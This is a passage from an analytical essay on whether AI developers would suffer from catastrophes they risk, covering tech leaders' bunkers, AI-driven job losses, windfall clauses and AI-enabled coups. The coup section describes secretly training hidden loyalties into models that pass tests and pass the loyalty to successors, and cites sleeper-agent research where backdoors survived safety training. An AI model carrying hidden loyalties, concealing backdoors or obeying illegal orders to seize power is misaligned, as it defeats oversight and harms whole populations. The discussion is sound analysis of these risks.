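The exposed developer in the worked example has an *L* of 200 and would take the risky step if *L* fell below 99. Suppose this developer owns a shelter that, if it works, cuts the loss to 50, because even a survivor would lose friends, a company and an ordinary life. If the shelter has a 20% chance of working, the true *L* is 170, and the developer should not take the step. But a developer who thinks the chance is 80% will put *L* at 80 and go ahead. The step looks worthwhile if the developer puts the chance above about 67%. A developer who believed the shelter would fail would be as careful as before, even if the shelter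 were excellent.

### What AI and technology leaders have prepared

Sam Altman's preparations are the best documented, because he described them himself. In 2016 he ran Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and led OpenAI with Elon Musk. In a conversation printed in The New Yorker and quoted by SFist (2016), he told some entrepreneurs that he prepared for survival. He had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. He also had land at Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. If a pandemic came, his backup plan was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

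Altman named three dangers: an engineered virus, an attack by AI, and nuclear war over scarce resources. In *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, Harrison Dupré (2025) presents Altman's stockpile as a precaution against an AI disaster, but most of it would be more useful against the other two dangers. According to Exame (2026), Altman now says he has reinforced-concrete basements, and he cited armed conflict as a recent reason to think harder about the subject.

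The journalist Karen Hao reports that in 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told new researchers, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." According to the extract in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, she heard this from a researcher who was in the room, and two other people confirmed that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) asked Sutskever and OpenAI for comment for *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* and got no reply.

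Sutskever's stated reason for the bunker was that governments would want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection. The bunker would therefore have protected them from other people. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever built it, but this is the only one of these cases that ties a shelter directly to the decision to launch. If scientists would hesitate to release AGI without protection, a bunker removes one of their reasons to wait.

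Wired reported in December 2023 that the plans of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for his property on the Hawaiian island of Kauai included an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet, with its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch and what looked like a blast-resistant door. According to Smith (2024), the talk of a "postapocalyptic bunker" came from anonymous workers who were guessing. Zuckerberg disputes such accounts. He told Bloomberg that the structure was "just like a little shelter" and compared it to a basement. He has since bought about 1,000 more acres, bringing his land on Kauai to over 2,300 acres, according to Fortune (2026).

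Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, made the most quoted estimate of how common such preparations are. He told The New Yorker in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", according to domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017). His estimate was a well-connected man's guess, and it included anything from an elaborate bunker to a discreet house abroad, as Exame notes. Some people buy homes in New Zealand simply because they like the country. An estate agent who sells luxury homes there told CNN that none of his clients say they are preparing for the end of the world, according to NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan*.

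The German magazine Der Spiegel returned to the subject in its issue of 27 November 2026, though its cover story was mainly about the political power of technology billionaires, judging by the summary in Главком's *Технологічні мільярдери створюють новий світовий порядок*. According to Life.ru's Russian summary, *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026), some members of the technology elite are building shelters stocked with food, while others are buying weapons, medicines and radiation protection. These supplies closely resemble Altman's list from 2016, so they may not be new evidence.

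Many wealthy people prepare for disasters that have nothing to do with AI. In the Fresh Air radio interview *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, Evan Osnos, who wrote the 2017 New Yorker article, said their fears included a pandemic, an earthquake in San Francisco and the breakdown of American politics. Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, had eye surgery so that he wouldn't depend on glasses if society collapsed. Some worried about AI, but mainly that people who lost their jobs to it would turn on its builders. Few of those Osnos described worked on advanced AI, so their habits are only a rough guide to what its developers do.

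### How much faith the owners have in their shelters

Owning a shelter is weak evidence that the owner expects it to work, because shelters cost billionaires so little of their wealth. Zuckerberg's whole compound cost an estimated $270 million when his fortune was over $200 billion, or little more than 0.1% of his wealth. Someone that rich might buy a shelter even if they thought it had only a one in twenty chance of ever saving them. People with smaller fortunes can buy simpler shelters. Exame reports that the Czech company Oppidum sells a basic luxury model from €7.5 million, and an apartment in a converted missile silo in Kansas cost about $3 million when Osnos visited.

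The owners' own statements are more informative. Altman told The Atlantic in 2023 that he could live in the woods for a long time, but that no gas mask would help anyone in the worst AI future. Huffman thought he could hole up for "a while". Several of the people Osnos interviewed expected society to decline gradually, giving them time to leave.

Judging by these remarks, they trust private protection most against a temporary breakdown or angry crowds, and Altman, at least, doesn't trust it against a hostile AI. If other developers agree with him, their shelters don't weaken the shared-fate argument for extinction, but could still weaken it for pandemics, blackouts and unrest.

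### Whether the protection would work

Storing food for a family in a private shelter is easier than providing for the staff. About 900 kilograms of rice would give a family of four enough calories for a year, and it would fit in a garage. Keeping one guard post staffed around the clock takes four guards working 42 hours a week each, so a shelter with two posts, a doctor and a mechanic would need ten employees. In a pandemic, employees who went home at night could bring the virus back, so their families would have to move in too. If each employee brought a partner and two children, the shelter would hold 44 people instead of four and need about ten tonnes of rice a year.

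The owner also has to give the guards a reason to stay loyal. RTÉ's *The ultra rich are spending big to prepare for a major disaster* recounts how the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff was invited to speak about the future of technology and found an audience of five rich men who wanted advice on surviving a disaster. Rushkoff says one of them asked how he could keep control of his guards after the collapse, when money might be worthless. According to Vesti.bg's *Оцеляването на най-богатите*, Rushkoff tells people like this that preparing for a crisis is a team sport, because neighbours who can't survive on their own will pound on the bunker door and drag the owner out.

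A shelter's equipment can also fail, and its occupants can get sick or injured. The developer of the Kansas silo told Osnos that it could support 75 people and run indefinitely on wind power, geothermal energy, indoor vegetables and farmed fish. This was a seller's claim, and nobody had tried running a shelter that way for years on end. The nearest thing to a test is Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. One of them cut off a fingertip within weeks and had to leave for surgery. Oxygen later fell from about 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more. An ordinary shelter has an easier task because it can draw filtered air from outside, but it might not have engineers and a hospital within reach, as Biosphere 2 did.

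These weaknesses matter more the longer people have to stay inside. After a cyberattack on the power grid, a well-stocked house might be enough for weeks or months. In a pandemic, people might have to stay inside until there was a vaccine. In 2020 that took about 11 months from the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome, with factories and laboratories working throughout. Private protection could work for that long if the family got inside before any of them caught the virus. If the disaster also destroyed the industries that make vaccines and spare parts, it might never be safe to come out.

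An island avoids some of these problems because it can hold a whole society, with farms, hospitals and power stations. In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, ranked island nations as refuges from a pandemic severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. But an island keeps a virus out by closing its border, and in March 2020 New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents. Thiel could have entered because he had become a citizen in 2011. His friend Altman, who apparently had neither citizenship nor residence, would have needed an exemption. Despite Thiel's wealth, the local council refused him permission in 2022 to build a partly buried lodge.

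Researchers also judge refuges by a lower standard than a selfish developer would. In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), the philosopher Nick Beckstead asked whether refuges would help humanity rebuild. He doubted that purpose-built ones would add much, partly because submarines, government bunkers and remote communities already give some people a chance of surviving. A few thousand survivors on an island might be enough to save the species. Their survival lowers the developer's *L* only if the developer is among them, and even then most of the world that gave the fortune its value would be gone.

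A hostile AI is the hardest case, because it could search for people. Shelters are difficult to hide. Builders and suppliers know where they are, planning files describe some of them, and newspapers have reported on Zuckerberg's. An AI that controlled satellites could also look for waste heat. If it had a 10% chance of finding a given shelter each year, the people inside would have about a 12% chance of remaining hidden for 20 years.

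An AI that was merely indifferent to people might not search for survivors. A shelter could then help someone through the first months, for instance if the AI had released a virus. But the survivors would live in a world the AI controlled, and they could do little to stop it from later taking their land or power supply.

### Value skimmers and value surfers

The sociologist Ulrich Beck made a version of the shared-fate argument in *Risk Society*, first published in German in 1986. He wrote that modern dangers such as radioactive fallout have a "boomerang effect" because they eventually reach the people who produce them or profit from them. Dean Curran, a sociologist at the University of Calgary, puts more weight on class than Beck did. His 2016 book uses the 2008 financial crisis and climate change to argue that class still matters greatly in a society facing such dangers, according to LSE's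 *Book Review* (2017). *Risk Mismatches and Inequalities* (Curran, 2021) extends this work to elites in the North American oil and gas industry.

People who profit from a danger can also be divided by whether they are exposed to it. "Value surfers" are exposed, like an investor whose savings are all in the risky company, while "value skimmers" avoid the danger. The shared-fate argument applies only to surfers.

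One person can be both a skimmer and a surfer. The top executives of Lehman Brothers, the bank whose collapse deepened the 2008 crisis, lost a great deal on the shares they still held. But Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues at Harvard calculated that the top five had taken out about $1 billion in bonuses and share sales since 2000. An AI developer could similarly be a skimmer in a distant blackout and a surfer in a takeover.

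Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that many of those making the decisions might think their fortunes and bunkers make them "more immune to risk" than they are. She offered no evidence about particular people, and Altman's remark about gas masks suggests that he does not overestimate his protection in the worst case. But any executives she is right about take risks like skimmers and will suffer like surfers, as the developer with the 80% belief would. Barnett's remedy of better information would help with these executives, though not with real skimmers.

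Véliz also said that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions, and compared the executives to bankers in the 2008 crisis.

Private protection also competes with prevention. In the worked example, the exposed developer's expected loss is 2 and everyone's combined expected loss is 100. A shelter that halves *L* and safety work that halves the chance of catastrophe would each save the developer 1, but the safety work would save everyone together 50. A purely selfish developer will choose whichever is cheaper. If it buys the shelter, the same safety work is then worth only 0.5 to it, so it has less reason to pay for that work.

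Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, makes a similar complaint about Silicon Valley's survivalists. When people tell him their plans for the apocalypse, he asks how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. He would rather they spent the money easing the social tensions they fear.

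## Mass unemployment that makes AI owners richer

Some of Silicon Valley's survivalists feared that people who lost their jobs to AI would turn on its builders. The same job losses could make those builders much richer, which would increase *E*, the formula's term for the developer's own gain from the catastrophe.

### How lost wages become AI income

Economists often explain this with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that divides the tasks of production between workers and machines. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, which by itself lowers labour's share of income, the part that people receive as pay.

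Wages may still rise, for two reasons. Automation makes products cheaper, so people buy more and firms need more workers for the tasks that machines can't do. People also invent new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Workers do worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are, because they lose the work and the saving is too small to create much demand elsewhere. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) notes that new tasks have tended to stabilise the labour market in the past. But it also cites David Autor and colleagues' finding that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

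Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in a 2019 chapter on AI and income distribution, describe two ways AI can increase inequality. The people who develop it earn a surplus because others can't easily copy what they sell. AI also changes wages and the prices of other goods, so a translator's wage might fall while the price of computer chips rises. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Without that compensation, workers can become poorer even as the economy grows.

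Suppose a firm employs 100 people to answer customers' questions. It pays each $50,000 a year, has revenue of $6 million, and has no other costs. It then replaces 80 of them with an AI service that costs $20,000 per job.

| Who receives the firm's revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | $5.0m | $1.0m |
| AI supplier | $0 | $1.6m |
| The firm's owners | $1.0m | $3.4m |

Labour's share of the firm's revenue falls from 83% to 17%. If half of the 80 workers who lost their jobs find new ones at $40,000 and the rest find none, their combined earnings fall by $2.4 million a year. The firm's owners gain the same amount, and the AI supplier gets $1.6 million in new revenue.

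The supplier doesn't keep all of it. Anthropic spent about 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*. At that rate, about $0.9 million would go to the owners of chips and data centres, leaving the supplier about $0.7 million for salaries, research and profit.

Competition can shift these gains to customers. If the firm's rivals buy the same AI, they will all cut prices, and customers will get much of the owners' extra $2.4 million. If several AI companies sell equally good models, they will undercut one another too. Developers therefore profit a lot from displacement only while their models are better than the alternatives or computing power is scarce.

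AI companies can profit from tools that help workers, but they could earn more from AI that replaces them. An employer would pay up to $10,000 a year for AI that makes a $50,000 worker 20% more productive, and up to $50,000 for AI that does the whole job. About 160 million people work in the United States. If AI replaced a fifth of them and employers paid $20,000 a year per job, AI suppliers would receive $640 billion a year.

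### When job loss becomes a catastrophe

Job loss is a catastrophe when it takes away the livelihoods of tens of millions of people for years, and neither new work nor public support replaces most of what they have lost. A high unemployment rate alone doesn't meet this definition. If a fifth of workers lost their jobs but the state replaced most of their pay, many would feel bored or useless, though few would go hungry. A rate of 10% could do more harm if it lasted for decades in a country with no unemployment benefits.

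Losing a job can also kill people. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the year after the loss, the men's death rate was 50–100% higher than one would otherwise have expected.

The catastrophe might happen far from the companies that profit. More than a million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs. If American AI replaced them, most of the profit would go to the United States, where the Philippine government would struggle to tax it. Americans who lost their jobs might get help that Filipinos did not.

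### Evidence on jobs in 2026

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. American employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026 up to October, and unemployment stood at 4.1%, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November*. Some of this hiring came from the AI boom, since spending on data centre construction had nearly doubled in a year.

The best evidence of harm concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the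 exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81).

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners.

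But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The most exposed occupations also employ more graduates. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only about 9 points after adjusting for education. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, although AI could also have been the cause. The gap is also larger in this payroll sample than in national surveys.

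Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home, and beginners are harder to supervise and teach remotely. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the study included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero. The timing also fits, because junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, as *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out.

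Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and their own 18-point difference fell only to 15. The two studies may disagree because Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young employees up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler look at the mix of new hires up to 2025. Remote work could explain much of the early fall and AI more of the recent one, but nobody has shown this. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI.

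Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in national survey data for June, July and August 2026. If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment should have jumped when the class of 2026 left university. There was no jump relative to recent graduates in earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without a degree, even when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

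Later data suggest a slower harm. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations did not lose their jobs any faster, but they took longer to find new ones. This is compatible with Fairlie and Wu's result, because graduates can also take jobs in less exposed occupations.

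Counts of layoffs are less reliable, because they depend on the reasons employers give, and blaming AI may sound better than admitting to weak sales. Employers cited AI for 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* The monthly figure reached 38,579 in May but fell to 1,265 in October. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* reports that Goldman Sachs attributed 208,000 American job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off in an ordinary month.

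AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but the effects in these figures are not close to a catastrophe. The figures provide little evidence about the effects of stronger systems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman expects the current market, with little hiring and little firing, to last one more year and considers the wave of AI layoffs delayed.

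### What AI companies earn and what their leaders expect

The gains to AI companies have arrived much faster than the job losses. Financial Express, citing Anthropic's share-sale filing, reports that the company's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figures may be unaudited, because American rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in such a filing but not the half-year ones. The public figures for OpenAI are even less certain because they come mostly from its executives and press reports.

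Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the company's rise in value. Its operating loss was $693 million. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth then slowed in the third quarter.

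This revenue doesn't measure lost wages, because many customers use AI to get more out of the staff they have. Developers have grown rich without mass unemployment, but it would increase their earnings.

Several leaders of AI companies expect mass unemployment. Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Il Post's *La Silicon Valley vuole accumulare soldi finché si può* reports that he has described a future in which the economy grows by 10% a year while a fifth of people have no work. Elon Musk predicts mass unemployment and disorder, perhaps followed by an age in which goods cost almost nothing.

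These forecasts deserve some suspicion, because an executive who predicts that AI will replace millions of workers is also telling investors how much the company might sell. Il Post similarly notes that promises of abundance may reassure people who suspect that AI shares are overpriced. Still, the forecasts make it hard to argue that developers don't know about the danger. If Amodei is sincere, premise 2 of the shared-fate argument holds for him, yet his company keeps building AI.

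For some people, the prospect of mass unemployment is a reason to develop AI faster. Il Post quotes Sheridan Clayborne, a young employee of an AI start-up, who told the San Francisco Standard that this was the last chance to build a family fortune before joining a permanent underclass. A person who thinks this way fears unemployment but protects himself by owning part of the technology that causes it.

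### Falling demand

Workers are also customers, so if enough of them lose their pay, companies will sell less, which could hurt the owners of AI too.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show why this might not restrain anyone. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the lost demand, because the worker also bought from its rivals. Let *s* be the saving per job, ℓ the spending that the industry loses for each worker replaced, and *N* the number of equal firms. The firm loses only ℓ/*N* in sales for each worker it replaces. Replacement costs more in jobs where AI is harder to fit in, so each firm automates jobs until this extra cost reaches *s* − ℓ/*N*. If the firms acted together, they would stop earlier, when the extra cost reached *s* − ℓ.

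Suppose ten firms pay workers $50,000 each and can buy AI for $15,000 per job, a saving *s* of $35,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of that income after being displaced, so the industry loses ℓ = $17,500 in sales per displaced worker. The cost of integrating AI rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to $50,000 for the hardest. Acting separately, the firms replace about 67% of their workers and raise their profits by about $580 per original job. If they all stopped at 35%, they would gain about $3,060 per original job. The firms' owners therefore miss most of the possible gain, and workers lose more than they had to. No firm can do better by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales.

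The model includes the price of AI as a cost to the firms but leaves out the company that receives it. At $15,000 per replaced job, the AI supplier earns almost twice as much when the firms replace 67% of their workers as when they replace 35%, even though the excess automation hurts the firms.

AI owners' gains can't last if the customers they depend on go bankrupt. But a collapse in demand would hurt many other people before it reached AI companies, and governments would probably try to stop it by cutting interest rates or handing out money, which would also protect AI owners. Even a developer who foresaw the collapse would gain little by stopping alone, because the collapse would depend too little on any one company. The shared loss drops out of Tan's model of a race for the same reason. Falling demand could therefore cost AI owners a great deal without deterring them.

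### Taxes and expropriation

A government could redistribute the gains to people without work, which might repair much of the harm but not discourage firms from replacing workers. The firm that gained $2.4 million by replacing 80 people would still gain $1.2 million after a 50% tax on profits, so it would make the same choice. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task would work better, if it equalled the demand that rivals lose when the firm automates that task. In the example with ten firms, that would be $15,750 per job.

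Whether a tax would stop an AI developer depends on how likely the developer thinks mass unemployment is. In the earlier example, the enriched developer had an *E* of 20, an *L* of 5 and a *B* of 1. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, even a tax that took all of *E* would not stop this developer, who would then be in the same position as the sheltered one. But mass unemployment would not be a rare accident. If the developer thought it had a 50% chance of happening, a tax that took more than 80% of *E* would stop them. This assumes that the developer's own decision determines whether people lose their jobs. A company that expects its rivals to sell the same AI would face the tax-funded response whatever it did, and would rather face it with a larger market share.

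Governments can set very high taxes in an emergency, as Britain did in 1940 when it raised its tax on excess wartime profits to 100%. A state could also seize a company's data centres or shares, which would cost the owners more than their recent gains. But people without work might have less influence over such decisions than they do now, and foreign workers have no vote.

Taxes usually arrive years after the harm, but investors who expect a heavy tax in 2032 will pay less for the shares today. AI shares fell sharply the day after the American elections of November 2026 on fears that politicians would restrict data centres, according to PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026), a commentary published on a conservative website. In October, some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's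 IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports. That cut shows how quickly owners can lose money on paper, though politics was not its obvious cause.

Of the three routes, taxation is the most likely to impose large, early losses on AI owners, provided they believe the tax is coming. A government would have to announce it before the jobs disappeared, and investors would have to expect later governments to keep it.

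### Unrest

Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, has said that AI may need to slow down because it could move too fast for society and cause unrest. Anger could come before the layoffs. Unemployment had just fallen when a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that 45.3% of people expected it to be higher in a year, the largest share since April 2020, according to UA.News' *US unemployment falls to 4.1% amid layoffs and automation*.

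Past attacks on machines had mixed results. From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines they blamed for lower wages and lost work, and in 1812 some of them murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of troops, and the machines stayed. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 had more success, although the courts punished them severely. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

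Data centres are easier to guard than hundreds of scattered barns, and customers can use them from another country. Executives can hire bodyguards. Unrest could still frighten a founder more than a tax would, because it threatens the founder's family as well as the fortune. But the founder might respond with better security, or by supporting payments to people who lose their jobs, instead of building AI more slowly.

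Sam Altman supported such payments for years, in the form of an unconditional basic income for everyone. Il Post reports that he has since changed his mind and now thinks that an income alone would not satisfy people, and that they need a share in the new wealth and a say in the future.

### The windfall clause

AI companies could also promise in advance to share their gains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed such a promise, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) worked out the details. A company that signs the clause commits to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits it later makes from AI. The clause defines "extremely large" relative to world economic output. A company gives up little by signing early, because it probably won't make such profits.

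The clause could also make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of AI races. In that model, each company chooses a level of safety, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and more safety slows it down. The winner's level of safety is its lead over the second company divided by *e*, which measures how bad a rival's victory would be for a company compared with a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.8, safety is 25%.

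If every company promises to donate half of the prize, losing matters less, because a rival's victory also pays for causes that the loser values. If each company regards the donations as only a tenth as bad as a disaster, the effective *e* falls to about 0.42 and safety rises to about 47%. Companies also have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. The promise would take effect only if all the competitors signed, so no company would have to donate while a rival kept everything.

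This result depends on shared fate, because the model gives every company a payoff of zero in a disaster, so they all want to avoid it. Mass unemployment would leave the winner with its prize, so a selfish company would have much less reason to sign. Bova and colleagues also repeat a warning from O'Keefe and colleagues that a company with windfall profits might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to make it pay.

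The clause might not pay out in a jobs catastrophe anyway, because it depends on profits rather than job losses. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a threshold of 1% would be $1.2 trillion. In the earlier example, 32 million people lost their jobs and AI suppliers received $640 billion. After paying for computing at Anthropic's rate, those suppliers would have about $290 billion left between them, so no company would come near the threshold.

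No frontier AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI had something similar from 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and promised the rest to the non-profit that controlled it. The company removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead.

Kahawatungu reports a smaller promise in Anthropic's filing, that 5% of the company's shares will go to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". The fund's advantage over the clause is that it doesn't require enormous profits first. At a company valuation of $1.5 trillion, the fund's shares would be worth $75 billion. Divided among the 32 million workers in the example, that would be a one-time payment of about $2,300 each.

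## Seizures of power with developers on the winning side

Job losses are a side effect of selling AI, and a developer can regret them while profiting from them. When a small group seizes control of a country, the harm is the goal, because the group succeeds only if everyone else loses the ability to vote it out, take it to court or stop it in any other way.

The shared-fate argument fits a seizure of power by developers worse than it fits any other catastrophe. The winners are an extreme case of the enriched developer in the worked example. Better information wouldn't restrain them, because they know what they are doing. A selfish plotter has a reason to hold back only if the attempt might fail or an ally might turn on them after it succeeds.

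### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that once advanced AI can do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, a leader would no longer have to persuade those people to cooperate. A very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup, including in an established democracy. The report describes three ways this could happen.

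A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to whoever is in charge. A system built only to follow its commander would carry out illegal orders that a human officer could refuse. Each step of the replacement might look like ordinary modernisation, since armies already expect obedience.

Hidden loyalties would suit people inside an AI company better. A chief executive or a few engineers could secretly train a model to favour them and to behave normally until it had a chance to act. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The army might later buy the successors, test them, find nothing wrong and put them in charge of its drones.

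Some evidence suggests that safety training can miss this kind of tampering. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better. A loyalty that could guide a model through a whole coup would be much harder to build than this simple trigger.

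The third way is exclusive access, in which a few people at an AI company or in government might keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, break into networks or influence the public. This would matter most if AI sped up its own development. A three-month lead would make the leader's systems about 1.7 times as capable as a rival's if capability doubled every four months, and eight times as capable if the doubling time fell to one month.

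Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) adds an account of how a group could keep power once it had it. AI could read a whole population's communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government. Armed drones could follow individual citizens, and personalised propaganda could wear down their resistance over months or years. Like Davidson and his co-authors, Amodei thinks autocrats are now limited because they need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse.

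### The premises and the objections to them

The argument that AI makes coups much easier depends on these premises:

- AI becomes good enough to replace most of the people a ruler needs.
- Armies, governments and companies give it that work, and a few people control it.
- The systems carry out illegal orders.
- Nobody else is strong enough to stop them.

The first premise isn't true yet. AI can already break into computer networks, but holding a capital city also takes vehicles, fuel and weapons, and factories might need years to build enough armed robots. But plotters rarely need a whole army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so a small force can succeed if it controls broadcasts and communications. AI that could jam messages and imitate commanders might therefore be enough for a coup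 long before robots could replace the infantry.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep the second premise from coming true. Generals who let AI take over their work would make themselves dispensable, and they could protect themselves by keeping people in command and buying AI from several suppliers, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend. But a general who insists on human approval for every shot may lose to a foreign army that doesn't. This pressure makes some automation likely, but it doesn't force an army to give one person control of all its systems, so rules about who commands them could still help.

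Staff could refuse to build systems that obey illegal orders. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Staff don't always use their influence against the person in charge, though. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Staff will also have less influence if a company can carry on without them. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from 2026, that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies.

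AI systems might refuse to help with a seizure of power. In its published constitution, Anthropic tells its Claude models not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Such a rule could stop a minister who had only bought the product. It protects less against the people who train the model, because they could train a version without the rule. To rule this out, outsiders would have to check which model the company was running and how it had been trained.

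The most obvious reply to the last premise is that a company would have rivals. If three companies have about equally good systems, none can easily overpower a government that can buy from the other two. But Amodei points out that each of several equally matched powers could still repress its own population, because ordinary people would have no comparable AI to defend themselves. He adds that a leader whose AI improves itself might pull away from the others.

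Courts can stop a company or a president as long as the people with weapons accept their rulings. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills the same day. A person who commanded an AI army could ignore such a ruling. Courts would be most useful early, when a judge could still stop a company from hiding its systems or a government from buying illegal ones.

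For now, these objections are strong enough to make such a coup unlikely. But most of them weaken as people hand more work to AI, because generals, staff and judges have influence only while others depend on or obey them. Competition between companies might last longer, unless one company gets far ahead.

### What developers say about seizing power

In the January essay, Amodei ranks the groups most likely to misuse AI to gain power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that lead in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that including his own industry is "somewhat awkward" for him.

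His case against the companies is that they own large data centres, train the best models, know most about using them, and in some cases talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what an AI autocracy would need is illegal for a company to build, or would at least look very suspicious. But he thinks a company could use its products to "brainwash" its customers, and that the way AI companies are run deserves a lot of scrutiny.

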